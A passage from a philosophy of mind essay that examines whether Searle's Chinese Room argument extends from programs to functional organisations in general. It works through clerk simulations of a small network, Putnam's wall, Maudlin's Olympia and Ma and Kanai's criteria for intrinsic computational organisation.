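The man in the room can report on an organisation only if he has carried it out. The question of how much one person can carry out by following rules predates the Chinese Room. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions with pencil and paper, as the man in the Chinese Room does. Turing wrote a set of these instructions for playing chess. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the person following them need not know how to play chess, or even that he is playing it.

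Searle thought in 1980 that his argument would apply to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape, according to a finite table of rules. Turing modelled it on a clerk doing sums, so a clerk with enough time and paper can do whatever the machine does. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function that anyone could compute by following a definite procedure. A function here is only a pairing of inputs with outputs.

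### From networks to one man

The units of a neural network all work at once, whereas a man does one thing at a time. Searle gets from one to the other as follows:

1. A serial machine, which takes one step at a time, can do any computation that a parallel machine can do.
2. The man in the room can do whatever a serial machine does.
3. So he can do the computations of any network that answers questions in Chinese.
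4. He does not come to understand Chinese by doing them.
5. So no network understands Chinese solely by virtue of its computations.

Searle adds that researchers usually run their networks on ordinary serial computers anyway. In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Chalmers (1992) is more optimistic about networks than Searle, but he agrees that both designs are universal, so each can compute anything the other can.

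The argument is ambiguous because "computation" can mean either a function or the process that computes it. If it means the function, the first three steps hold, but sharing a function with something that understands may matter very little. A giant table pairing every Chinese question with an answer would compute the same function as a fluent speaker's program. Copeland notes that some critics mistook Searle's rule book for such a table and complained that he was telling them what they already knew. If "computation" means the process, the conclusion is much more interesting, but the equivalence of serial and parallel machines doesn't establish step 1, because it is a result about functions.

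### Three units and a clerk

A very small network shows the difference. It has three units, A, B and C, and each is either on (1) or off (0). At every tick of a clock all three change together, by these rules:

- new A = 1 if old B and old C are both 1, and otherwise 0
- new B = old A
- new C = old B

Suppose the network starts at (1,1,0), with the values in the order A, B, C. C is off, so A goes off. B takes A's old value, which is 1, and C takes B's old value, which is also 1. The new state is (0,1,1).

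A clerk tries to do the same on a sheet of paper with three boxes, overwriting the values in the order A, B, C.

| What the clerk does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| changes A to "B and C" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| changes B to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| changes C to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He ends with (0,0,0), which is wrong because he had already overwritten the old value of A when he reached B. No other order works for every starting state. The rule for A requires the old B and the rule for B requires the old A, so whichever he changes first, he overwrites a value he needs for the other. He needs to keep only one copy if he writes the old A on a scrap of paper, changes A, then changes C, and finally copies the value on the scrap into B.

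A second clerk uses a shortcut. From (1,1,0) the network goes through (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) to (0,0,0), where it stays. After five ticks it is at (0,0,0) from every starting state except (1,1,1), which never changes. To predict the state after five ticks, this clerk checks whether all three units are on at the start, and writes 111 if they are and 000 if they aren't. He computes the same function as the network does in five ticks, but he predicts the network without having its organisation, because nothing on his paper corresponds to the states in between.

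The careful clerk with the scrap of paper is a harder case. If we look only at the end of each round, his sheet has the right values, and it would have had the right values whatever it had started with. For example, if B's box had contained 0 at the beginning of a round, C's box would have contained 0 at the end. So the clerk and his paper together pass the counterfactual test that the bucket of water failed.

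The clerk and his paper do not match the network part for part. In the network, B acts on C directly, but on paper the clerk makes every change. If someone cuts the connection from B to C, the signal from A still reaches B, whereas if the clerk stops working, everything stops. The clerk also uses a scrap of paper that corresponds to nothing in the network. Once he has copied A onto it, altering the scrap affects B, but erasing A's box does not.

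Whether the clerk and his paper have the network's organisation therefore depends on how finely that organisation is described. They have it if it consists only of the sequence of the whole network's states, but not if it includes which parts act on which, and by what route. A functionalist may insist on the finer description, but then needs a reason to think that understanding depends on these details. Integrated information theory treats them as central, but it is a theory of consciousness rather than understanding.

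### Copeland on simulation

Copeland argues that Searle relies on a fallacy he himself exposed when he applies his argument about the man to networks. In Copeland's reconstruction, the man can simulate a serial computer, which can simulate the network, so the man can simulate the network. Doing so doesn't make him understand Chinese, and the argument concludes that the network doesn't understand it either.

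Searle often warns, with examples such as simulated storms, that a simulation need not have the powers of what it simulates. If S simulates N, and N understands Chinese, it does not follow that S does. Copeland points out that, by the same logic, if S does not understand Chinese, it does not follow that N doesn't. Both inferences fail if a network could understand Chinese while a simulation of it did not, and anyone who accepts Searle's warning has to allow for that possibility.

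This objection does not apply to the original room, because a man who manipulates symbols according to a program is a symbol manipulator, not a simulation of one. Copeland thinks Searle went wrong by overlooking that networks need not compute with symbols, whereas the man does when he works out their states on paper.

Searle could reply that his opponents believe computation is enough for understanding, so on their view it shouldn't matter who does the computing. Copeland answers with the distinction between exact and rough simulations that he also applies to the gymnasium. He accepts that an exact simulation of a computational process is that process, but someone who thinks understanding is such a process need not think that every rough simulation of it understands. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the careful clerk's simulation is exact enough. A functionalist who is not a computationalist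 has even less reason to accept the clerk as a substitute, since on that view the relevant process may not be a computation.

### Can the room run every program?

Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, raises a similar doubt about programs. He argues that the room cannot run every program, and that the Church–Turing thesis does not entitle Searle to assume that it can. If so, one could accept everything Searle says about the room and still hold that understanding consists in running a program that the room cannot run. Filipović (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, replies that to reach this conclusion Sprevak must either give up part of his criticism or combine it with one of the standard objections to Searle. If Filipović is right, the criticism is less independent than it appears, but it does not follow that the room can run every program.

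The computer scientists Petters and Jung (2018), in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, explain why the Church-Turing thesis covers less than people often suppose. It concerns procedures that receive all their input at the start and finish with a single output, as early computers did with a stack of punched cards. An operating system, by contrast, runs indefinitely, responds to interruptions and can consult a clock or a source of random numbers. Ways of describing such interactive processes don't all reduce to a single most powerful one. An interactive process with limited memory can do things that one without memory cannot, and one with unlimited memory can do still more. Petters and Jung conclude that results about simple programs don't automatically carry over to interactive ones, and that each kind needs to be examined separately.

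In a later paper, *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, Petters and Jung (2024) claim that this defeats the main purpose of the Chinese Room argument. That claim is too strong, because the man in the room can respond to interruptions, look at a clock and toss a coin. When critics proposed giving the program a robot body, Searle imagined the man also receiving the output of the robot's camera, as digits on a tape, without knowing what the digits meant. Petters and Jung concede in their earlier paper that new information might be as unintelligible to the man as the original symbols. Their argument removes the general guarantee that he can reproduce every process, but it doesn't show that he would fail with any particular one.

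### Organisations that no rule book captures

The careful clerk can work out every state of the three-unit network. But mathematicians can define organisations whose behaviour no clerk could work out by following a finite set of rules, though such organisations may not exist in nature.

The standard example of a problem that no program can solve in every case is deciding whether a given program, with a given input, will ever stop. Suppose some program H could always decide this correctly. One could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H's answer is yes, D runs for ever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and no such program can exist.

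In 1939 Turing described O-machines, which are Turing machines with an added "oracle", a component that answers in a single step questions that no Turing machine can answer. He did not say how an oracle might work, except that it could not be a machine. An O-machine still has a functional organisation in the relevant sense, because one can describe what each state brings about and which answers the oracle gives to which questions, but a clerk with a finite rule book can't reproduce that organisation.

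The computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found a similar result for neural networks in the 1990s. A network of the type they studied can compute whatever a Turing machine can if its connection strengths are fractions, and more if they can be any real numbers. A single real-valued strength can have infinitely many digits that follow no computable rule, and the network can use them as a list of answers, in which, say, the thousandth digit records whether the thousandth program stops. This works only if every digit, however far along, can affect what the network does. In a physical network with any noise, the digits beyond some point presumably could not, so a clerk could reproduce the network's behaviour using a rounded number. Petters and Jung mention this work but do not rely on it, because they doubt that richer input lets a system compute more functions than a Turing machine.

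The laws of nature may not permit any organisation of this kind. If so, only the constitutive reading of the organisation claim would have to cover O-machines, and they would be irrelevant to human understanding, because brains must have whatever human understanding consists in.

Roger Penrose thinks that brains do things no algorithm can reproduce. His best-known argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check, there is a true statement the system cannot prove. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so no such system captures their insight. He looks for an explanation in physical processes that no algorithm could reproduce. A common objection is that mathematicians can see the statement is true only if they know the system is consistent, and they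 may have no way of knowing this about a system complicated enough to describe their own reasoning.

Penrose's position is relevant even if his argument fails. He accepts that the Chinese Room refutes strong AI, and he seems to Chalmers to be a functionalist but not a computationalist. Chalmers says the step from functionalism to computationalism is very short for most people, because they believe, on the strength of the Church–Turing thesis, that a computation can capture any abstract causal structure. If Chalmers has read Penrose correctly, Penrose thinks the Chinese Room argument applies to computer programs but not to every functional organisation.

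### The man in the middle

Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the computational theory of mind, identified another difference between the room and the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought a robot might have beliefs if its states had the right causal connections to the world, and that a man sitting in its head was the wrong kind of connection. In 1991 he applied a similar idea to the program itself. He proposed that a system runs a program only if each state is the *proximate* cause of the next, with nobody in between to read the state and produce the next one. By this standard the man in the room does not run the program, so his failure to understand Chinese is not evidence about whether a brain that does run it would understand.

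According to Searle, Fodor was claiming, without argument, that the man fails to carry out the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to carry them out. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of his argument. His reply is a strong defence of the program claim. Turing's operator seems to carry out a chess program in a perfectly good sense, and part of the appeal of explaining the mind by programs was that it doesn't matter what carries out the steps.

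When the question is about functional organisation, it is defensible to treat A causing B directly as a different pattern from A causing a clerk to change B. But it is hard to decide what counts as direct. In a brain, one neuron usually affects the next by releasing chemicals, which are also intermediaries. Fodor would need to explain why chemicals are acceptable intermediaries and a clerk is not. He might say that the clerk has to consult a rule and decide to obey it, whereas a neuron does not.

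Block's colonists make this explanation doubtful, because they seem to think even though tiny pilots run their brains. Perhaps a conscious go-between doesn't prevent understanding if it works at a much smaller scale than the processes understanding depends on. Fodor's requirement would then be too strict, but we still couldn't infer from the go-between's ignorance whether the whole system understands.

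### Speed

Even if the clerk carries out all the right steps, he does so extremely slowly. Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what matters in its surroundings in time to act on it is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is inside. Maudlin disagreed two years later, arguing that even extreme slowness does not rule out thought or consciousness.

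Maudlin seems to have the better case about understanding. Someone who puzzles over a letter for a month may end up understanding it as well as someone who reads it in a minute, and Block took a similar view of his slow nation of China. Dennett's argument is more persuasive if the relevant roles are long-arm. Such roles include dealing with things in the world at the pace of events, and a system that takes a year to answer the waiter does not deal with hamburgers as a customer does.

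Timing inside the system is a separate issue from overall speed. Petters and Jung point out that a Turing machine's steps have an order but no durations. They mention how the brain combines the features of an object into a single perception, where it may matter that separate processes happen at the same moment. Suppose the small network had a fourth unit that came on only if signals from A and C arrived within a thousandth of a second of each other. The clerk could write down the two arrival times, subtract one from the other, and correctly work out whether the unit comes on, even though no two events in his own work have to happen within a thousandth of a second of each other.

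Maudlin could accept that this sort of timing is part of a functional role. If everything in the network ran a million times more slowly, including the interval that the fourth unit allows, the relative timing would stay the same. The clerk does not preserve even the relative timing, because he deals with the units one at a time.

### Giving the man an oracle

A defender of the organisation claim can grant that the man cannot reproduce every organisation, and ask why any of the others should understand Chinese. We have no reason to expect a system to understand anything just because no algorithm captures its behaviour. An oracle that reveals which programs stop, for example, does not help anyone understand the word "hamburger". Even if the room contained such an oracle, as a sealed box with a slot, the man would feed it symbols when the rules required it, copy down the answers, and understand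 no more Chinese than before.

This reply is right that being uncomputable does not explain understanding, and a functionalist who relied on uncomputability alone would have no theory of meaning. But with the oracle in the room, the man is once again only part of the system. Searle answered the systems reply by saying that the man could memorise the whole system, but the man cannot memorise the oracle, because no finite set of rules yields its answers.

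Having no reason to expect understanding is not a reason to deny it. Where the man cannot stand in for the system and report that he understands nothing, a defender of the organisation claim needs other grounds for thinking that understanding could be absent. Those grounds would have to come from a premise about causal roles in general, analogous to Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

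## From syntax to causal roles

Anyone who wants to extend Searle's conclusion to all functional organisations needs a counterpart of his third axiom, that syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics. If we put "functional organisation" where Searle has "program", the argument becomes:

1. A functional organisation is purely a pattern of what causes what.
2. Understanding has content: to understand a word is to grasp what it means.
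3. A pattern of what causes what is by itself neither constitutive of nor sufficient for content.
4. So no functional organisation is by itself sufficient for understanding.

Step 1 is true by definition, and step 2 is no more controversial than Searle's second axiom. Step 3 is a new claim. Unlike Searle's third axiom, it cannot be defended as true by definition, because the definition of a cause does not exclude content, and thoughts that are about something regularly cause other thoughts.

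Searle has another reason for his axiom, and this one may extend further. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he imagines that he decides to treat the Chinese symbols in the room as chess moves, while someone looking in through the window treats them as stock market predictions. He concludes that the symbols have no semantics of their own, since they allow any number of interpretations.

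A causal pattern can also fit more than one subject matter. If we remove the words for coins and drinks, the pattern of the drinks machine also fits a gate that opens after two short pulls on a rope or one long pull, and that opens and rings a bell if a long pull follows a short one. We would naturally read the second state as "five cents so far" in the drinks machine and "one short pull so far" in the gate, but the pattern alone gives no reason to prefer either reading.

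But the possibility of reinterpretation is not enough to establish step 3. An outsider could assign chess moves to the firings of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and the speaker would still understand Chinese. So a system can have content of its own even if other people can interpret it differently. Searle would say that something in the speaker's brain besides the pattern settles what her thoughts are about. He may be right, but the chess example does not show it. The example also works best for short-arm roles, since a long-arm role that includes actual hamburgers cannot be reinterpreted as chess.

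### A program that is running

Many of Searle's critics think his axiom does not cover even running programs. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) observes that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause anything, not even the addition of two and two. This is obvious and irrelevant, and he suspects that some people accept Searle's conclusion because they confuse this point with the claim that a *running* program cannot produce a mind. He takes Searle himself to mean the claim about running programs. In Dennett's restatement, if a material object lacks the power to cause mental phenomena, nobody can give it that power by programming it, that is, by "reorganizing the conditional dependencies of the transitions between its states". Dennett disagrees, and believes this kind of reorganisation is exactly what could give something a mind.

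Dennett's description of programming is almost a definition of functional organisation. If he has described Searle's view correctly, Searle was already committed to something close to the organisation claim. But then the axiom about syntax does not support that view by itself, because the axiom is true by definition only if "syntax" excludes conditional dependencies among the states of a physical object.

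Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that a program is more than a set of uninterpreted marks because its instructions make a machine do things. She thought this gave programs a first foothold in meaning, though only of a causal kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that the characters programmers type are sometimes just switches that turn a pixel red or make a car change gear. John Haugeland went further in 2002, arguing that we can make sense of a processor as executing a program only if it responds to the instructions as meaningful. That seems too generous, because a nickel makes the drinks machine go into S2 and we don't need to suppose that the nickel means anything to the machine. Boden's point is safer if we take it to show only that a running program is more than syntax.

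David Chalmers turned the objection into a parody in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is false, although the premises are as good as Searle's. The inference fails because, although the recipe is syntactic, a cook who follows it works with flour and an oven. Something true of an abstract description need not be true of the process that carries it out.

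The parody exposes a gap in the argument, but it does not show that organisation fills the gap. Recipes name their ingredients, and following the steps of a cake recipe with sand does not produce a cake. A defender of Searle can reply that this supports his point, because a cake's crumbliness depends on its ingredients as well as on how the cook combined them, and a program, unlike a recipe, leaves the ingredients open. So the parody is a good reply to anyone who argues directly from "programs are syntactic" to "running a program is not enough", but a functionalist must still argue that minds, unlike cakes, can be made from any suitable material.

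Searle could repeat his answer to the luminous room, that formal symbols have no physical powers and the hardware's powers are irrelevant to strong AI. But this leaves out causal organisation, which belongs to a physical system and has effects, but can be described without saying what the system is made of. Searle comes close to acknowledging it when he allows that symbols in a running machine have the power to bring about the next step. He treats this as a very small power, but a functionalist thinks that a mind is a sufficiently rich arrangement of such powers. So his answer cannot replace an argument for step 3.

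### Rules below the level of meaning

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey made a simpler objection in 2002. Computations operate on objects that we can identify by syntax alone, but these objects can and usually do have meanings too. A clerk who knows no French could sort French sentences by their first letter, and the sentences would still have their meanings. Similarly, the Ramsey sentence of a psychological theory identifies mental states without reference to what they are about, but those states can still be about something.

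Rey's point rules out a bad inference but doesn't explain where meaning comes from. The French sentences get their meanings from French speakers, and Searle could say that any symbols in a computer likewise get their meanings from people. Rey held that a person's states get their meaning from their computational organisation together with their causal relations to the world.

Chalmers's 1992 paper makes a more ambitious objection. Chalmers takes Searle's axiom to mean that no system that consists entirely of rule-following behaviour can have internal content, which is content that does not depend on the system's surroundings. (Searle holds that even a brain in a vat would have such content.) Chalmers thinks that brains refute the axiom, because they have content even though they consist entirely of rule-following behaviour. Everything in the brain follows the laws of physics, and whether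 each neuron fires depends on properties of its input signals that have nothing to do with meaning.

This argument is too quick as it stands. Searle's axiom concerns what syntax is enough for *by itself*, and he would say that brains have content because of their biology, not because they follow rules. If he is right, brains aren't a counterexample. But the example does show that the absence of meaning from a system's lowest-level rules is no evidence that the whole system lacks meaning.

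Chalmers then looks for the intuition that makes the axiom attractive and proposes a narrower version, that syntax at a certain level is never sufficient for semantic content *at the same level*. In traditional AI, the objects the program manipulates are also the ones supposed to have meaning. A program might contain a token labelled ELEPHANT. The label could equally be APPLE, because the token is a featureless lump that the program only needs to tell apart from others. The token consists of bits, but these always move together, and any other pattern of bits would do as well.

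In the neural networks that interest Chalmers, the rules apply to single units, and nobody claims that a single unit means anything. A pattern of activity across many units, each with its own effects, represents an elephant. If someone exchanged the patterns for "elephant" and "dog", the network would stop working properly, and adjusting its connections to compensate would disturb its other representations. Chalmers concludes that Searle's intuition counts against traditional programs much more than against networks of this kind. He says it is a mystery how meaning emerges from what lies below it, but adds that this is just as much a mystery for the brain.

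This distinction also divides functional organisations. If a functionalist describes a person at the level of neurons, the parts with causal roles are not the things that have content, so the narrower axiom does not apply. If the functionalist describes a person at the level of beliefs and desires, each state with content is a single node in the pattern, much like the ELEPHANT token, and anything can serve as that node if it fills the role, because roles are multiply realisable. A premise about causal roles modelled on Chalmers's version of the axiom would therefore count against common-sense functionalism but not against the finer-grained varieties, which is much less than step 3 claims.

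Even the common-sense functionalist can reply that a token might get its meaning from its interactions with all the other tokens. The meaning would then lie outside the token but inside the system, which might be enough, since Searle demanded content that the system has on its own. Chalmers considers this the most promising reply for traditional AI too.

### The wall that runs WordStar

Around 1990 Searle decided that he had conceded too much to his opponents. In the Chinese Room argument, he accepted that computers run programs and denied only that this gives them understanding. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990) questions whether running a program is a fact about a machine at all. He repeated the argument in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, and in a reply to correspondents in *The New York Review of Books* he called it a natural extension of the Chinese Room, since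 the older argument showed that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax and the new one showed that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

Searle begins with how computer scientists decide that something is a computer. They look for something they can treat as noughts and ones, such as voltages, the positions of cogs, or the presence or absence of water, rather than for actual noughts and ones. Searle draws two consequences. The first is that everything is a digital computer, since people can assign noughts and ones to anything. On this view, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any program that the brain runs. The second consequence, which he considers worse, is that computation exists only relative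 to someone who interprets a thing as computing.

Searle doesn't say how one would find WordStar in a wall, but Hilary Putnam had described a method in 1988. It relies on the premise that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice. Suppose someone puts a nickel, another nickel and then a dime into a drinks machine. Call the wall's condition at the start w0, and its conditions after each coin w1, w2 and w3. Let "S1" mean being in w0, w2 or w3, and "S2" mean being in w1.

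| | State of the machine | Condition of the wall | What the pairing calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | S1 | w0 | S1 |
| After a nickel | S2 | w1 | S2 |
| After another nickel | S1 | w2 | S1 |
| After a dime | S1 | w3 | S1 |

The wall has gone through the same states as the machine, and one can pair off its outputs in the same way. Finding a suitable wall took no skill, because the match comes entirely from a pairing made after the event.

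The obvious reply is the one that excluded Block's bucket of water. If the first coin had been a dime, the machine would have stayed in S1. The coins do not affect the wall, so it would still have gone into w1, which is paired with S2. The wall therefore gives the wrong result for a coin that nobody inserted. Block and Haugeland both answered Searle along these lines in 2002. Haugeland added that a system must be able to reliably write its symbols and later read them, which it cannot do with patterns picked out in a wall after the event.

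Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, gives two reasons why Putnam's objects fail to implement the automaton. First, their transitions are unreliable, because a slight change in the surroundings would have put the rock or wall into a quite different state. Second, the pairing of physical states with machine states covers only those that came up on the actual run, whereas the machine's table also specifies what happens from all the others.

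### A clock with a knob

Chalmers then shows that these requirements are weaker than they look, at least for systems that receive no inputs. The network of three units A, B and C, whose states a clerk could track on paper, is such a system. Its states can be mapped onto a clock that counts reliably upwards from 1 and has a knob that stays wherever one puts it. With the knob in position 1, the first six readings stand, in order, for the six states that the network goes through from (1,1,0) to (0,0,0), and all later readings stand for (0,0,0). This leaves two states, (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). With the knob in position 2, reading 1 stands for (1,0,0), reading 2 for the next state, (0,1,0), and so on. With the knob in position 3, every reading stands for (1,1,1), which never changes.

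The clock now satisfies every conditional about the network, because from any of the eight states it would reliably go on to the state that the rules prescribe. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a knob of this sort can match any automaton without inputs. So satisfying the conditionals about total states is still not enough to distinguish a network from a clock.

In the network, one can switch off B and see that C goes off at the next tick. One can't do this with the clock, because it has no separate parts that correspond to A, B and C. In an earlier paper, *On implementing a computation*, Chalmers (1994) says that a system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He works this out for automata whose states have several components, as the network's do. To implement one of these, a system needs distinct parts that affect one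 another in the corresponding ways. A wall or a clock does not have them, and Chalmers concludes that Searle's criticism fails.

The reply succeeds by making programs less abstract. On this view, a system runs a program only if its parts act on each other in a particular pattern.

### Parts that never move

Tim Maudlin raised a problem for the appeal to what would have happened if the input had been different. In "Computation and Consciousness" (1989) he describes a Turing machine that computes with troughs of water, and supposes that running it on a certain input produces a conscious experience. He then designs a second machine, Olympia, to carry out only that run. Olympia's troughs are arranged in the order they are used, so its moving part just travels along the row, changing each in turn. Like a player piano, it follows a fixed sequence. Olympia would have gone wrong on a different input,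 so it is not running the program.

Maudlin next attaches a copy of the original machine at each step. If a trough is in a condition that the fixed sequence does not allow for, the copy for that step takes over and continues correctly. Olympia would now respond correctly to every input, so it passes the test that the wall failed. But on the actual run nothing unexpected happens, and the copies never move. If someone jams the links to them, Olympia no longer runs the program, although everything that moves during the run moves exactly as before.

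Maudlin thinks it incredible that parts which do nothing could determine whether a machine is conscious. If he is right, consciousness cannot depend on running a program, because whether Olympia runs one depends on the idle copies. His argument also threatens functionalism in general, since Block's definition of functional organisation requires a system to satisfy conditionals about inputs that never arrive. The Olympia argument could therefore be used to argue for the organisation claim without any premise about syntax.

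A functionalist can answer that an organisation consists of causal relations, and that what would have happened in other circumstances is only a test for them. A hospital's reserve generator would keep the lights on in a power cut, but today the mains is keeping them on. Similarly, the copies would make Olympia respond correctly if its input had been different, but on this run the contents of one trough do not cause the change in the next. So Olympia lacks the original machine's causal organisation even with the copies attached.

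This answer deals with Olympia but not with a simpler case. Suppose someone removes every part of the original machine that this run does not use. Every cause that operates during the run remains, but the machine no longer satisfies its table. If the removal makes no difference to experience, perhaps only the actual sequence of events matters. That would be awkward for functionalists too. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running its program. If that sequence were enough for a mind, walls would have minds after all.

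Maudlin's argument is less forceful when applied to understanding. It is odd to suppose that idle parts affect what someone feels at a given moment, but understanding a word is at least partly an ability, and abilities regularly depend on parts that are not in use. A bridge's capacity to carry a lorry, for example, depends on beams that bear little weight while the road is empty. Similarly, whether a woman silently reading a menu understands "hamburger" depends partly on how she would answer questions that nobody is asking her. Olympia is more troubling for someone who holds, with Searle, that understanding requires at least potential consciousness.

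### If computation is observer-relative

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle grants that a tighter definition of computation, which requires the right causal relations among program states, could probably keep walls from counting as running every program. He thinks this does not help, because the deeper problem is that syntax is observer-relative. Rey objects that Searle infers this from the fact that physics does not define syntactic properties, but physics does not define rivers or kidneys either, and they don't depend on observers.

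Suppose, however, that Searle is right that computation exists only relative to an interpreter. The program claim is then very secure, because a Chinese speaker understands Chinese whether or not anyone interprets her, so her understanding can't consist in a property that she has only because of an interpreter. But the argument gives no support to the organisation claim, because causal organisation doesn't depend on an interpreter. A second nickel releases a drink from a drinks machine whether or not anyone interprets the machine. If every observer disappeared, the words "nickel" and "drink" would disappear too, but a second disc of the right size and weight would still release a can.

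Searle's own examples confirm that, by his own standard, causal roles are intrinsic, in the sense that they are not observer-relative. To explain why computers are special, he contrasts them with carburettors and thermostats. We classify these by the physical effects they produce, which is why nobody claims to be able to make carburettors out of pigeons. He also says that hearts intrinsically pump blood. Carburettors and hearts are the functionalist's standard examples of things with a functional role.

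Searle later argued that functions are observer-relative too, because the heart is *for* pumping blood only relative to our interests. His argument does not affect functional roles in Block's sense, which involve only causes and effects, and Searle accepts that the heart's effects on the blood are facts about nature.

Searle could instead treat computation as a real causal process, as most of his critics do. An argument against programs might well then apply to other causal processes. But the axiom about syntax would no longer be true by definition, and he would have to rely on the thought experiment to show that a computational process does not produce understanding. So no single reading of "syntax" makes the axiom both a logical truth and relevant to causal organisation.

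One could try to close this gap by arguing that causal organisation involves observers too. Somebody has to decide which physical conditions count as the same state, and different decisions can yield different organisations. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* discusses cases in which one physical system implements several automata at once, which would be a problem if each were sufficient for a different mind.

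A simple electronic part can compute two different functions, depending on how we group its voltages. It has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. Suppose we count high as 1 and the other two levels as 0. The output is then 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the part computes "and". If we instead count low as 0 and the other two levels as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the part computes "or". Under either grouping, the part would still have given the right output if its inputs had been different.

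This problem is less serious than the one about the wall. The part has both patterns, since each follows from how its three voltages depend on one another, and no grouping of those voltages would make it a word processor. An observer selects one of the patterns but does not create it. The question of grain remains. If a system has many organisations at once, a functionalist has to say which of them matters for understanding, and why the answer does not depend on the observer.

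### Organisation without an interpreter

Ma and Kanai (2026) try to answer this question for consciousness in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They concede that symbols that an outsider assigns cannot make anything conscious, but hold that consciousness could still depend on computational organisation that belongs to the system itself. For example, it is a convention that a certain voltage in a transistor means "1", but not that this voltage opens a gate and drives the next transistor.

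They propose two criteria that any organisation must meet to be a candidate.

The first test, system-intrinsic instantiation, requires a property to stay the same however we rename the system's variables, as long as the renaming doesn't change the system's dynamics. Similarly, a triangle's angles don't change if someone swaps the names of the x- and y-axes. Being "heads" in a coin bet fails this test, because nothing about the coin determines which side is heads.

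The second, causal-dynamical organisation under intervention, has two parts. The system's variables must constrain one another, so that changing one alters what the others do next. These relations must also hold when someone intervenes and sets a variable to a new value, and not merely appear in a record of what the system happened to do.

| System | Ma and Kanai's verdict |
|---|---|
| A lookup table that copies a network's answers | fails, because it has no organised set of variables that constrain one another |
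| A recording that replays a network's activity | fails, because changing a state halfway through does not have the effects it would have in the network |
| A metal strip that bends as it gets warmer | responds reliably to intervention, but fails because it has only one relevant variable |
| A Hopfield network, a simple network that settles into stored patterns | passes, though it is not a plausible candidate for consciousness |

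The last case matters because Ma and Kanai regard their criteria as necessary but not sufficient. A theory of consciousness would have to add further conditions, such as requiring that a system have a model of itself.

To explain why arguments like Searle's go wrong, Ma and Kanai distinguish three kinds of choice people make when they describe a system. The first is the choice of labels. The same series of voltages could be Beethoven's Fifth, the same music backwards and upside down, or a list of share prices, and nothing about the voltages favours any of these. The second is the choice of what to include in the system, which variables to use and which interventions to consider. Scientists make this choice, but it can turn out to be wrong because it leads to predictions about what will happen when they intervene, whereas changing the labels changes no prediction. The third is the choice of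 grain. Ma and Kanai think that once the variables and interventions are in place, the system's own dynamics can determine the grain. For example, it could be the one at which the present state is most informative about the next.

Ma and Kanai believe that Searle's arguments, and a recent argument by Alexander Lerchner, succeed only against views that locate consciousness at the level of labels. Lerchner holds that we already impose an interpretation when we identify a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state". Ma and Kanai reply that identifying a state by what it does under intervention is different from giving it a name.

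This reply seems right about labels but weaker about grain. The electronic part with three voltages has both an "and" pattern and an "or" pattern, and neither is a mere label. A rule that selects the most informative grain would pick out one of them, or the full description with all three voltages, but other rules might give a different result. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that the choice of rule depends on what one takes consciousness to be. So the dynamics can determine a grain only after a theory has specified what to look for. That is normal in science and doesn't make the organisation observer-relative, but it does mean that a functionalist can't use the criteria to work out which organisation is the important one.

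Olympia is also a problem for the second criterion. With the copies attached, Olympia would respond correctly if someone intervened on its troughs, even though it is otherwise a recording. Ma and Kanai could exclude it by requiring that the variables actually constrain one another during the run, which would fit the spirit of their criterion.

Much of Ma and Kanai's position also applies to understanding. If a speaker's understanding does not depend on anyone's interpretation, then neither can an organisation that constitutes it. Ma and Kanai note that people who reserve the word "computation" for symbols with an outside interpreter may not want to call their view computational. Whatever one calls such organisations, they are not observer-relative, and the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics does not show that they fail to constitute understanding.

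Ma and Kanai call these organisations intrinsic, however, only in the sense that they do not depend on an observer. The three-unit network has its organisation whether or not anyone describes it, but that organisation consists entirely in how A, B and C affect one another. A critic can therefore accept everything Ma and Kanai say about observers and still object that a structure of relations, even a real one, is the wrong kind of thing to constitute understanding.

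## The argument from relational roles to missing understanding

In the drinks machine, S2 is the state that a nickel brings about from S1, and in which another nickel releases a drink. From the machine's table we learn how S2 connects with other things, but nothing about what S2 is in itself. Understanding seems different. A woman who understands Chinese has this feature herself, and she would keep it if she were alone on an island. This contrast suggests an argument that would cover every functional organisation at once, without a new crowd or a new set of pipes for each:

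1. A functional organisation consists wholly in relations among states, inputs and outputs.
2. Understanding is an intrinsic feature of whoever has it.
3. Relational facts do not by themselves fix intrinsic facts.
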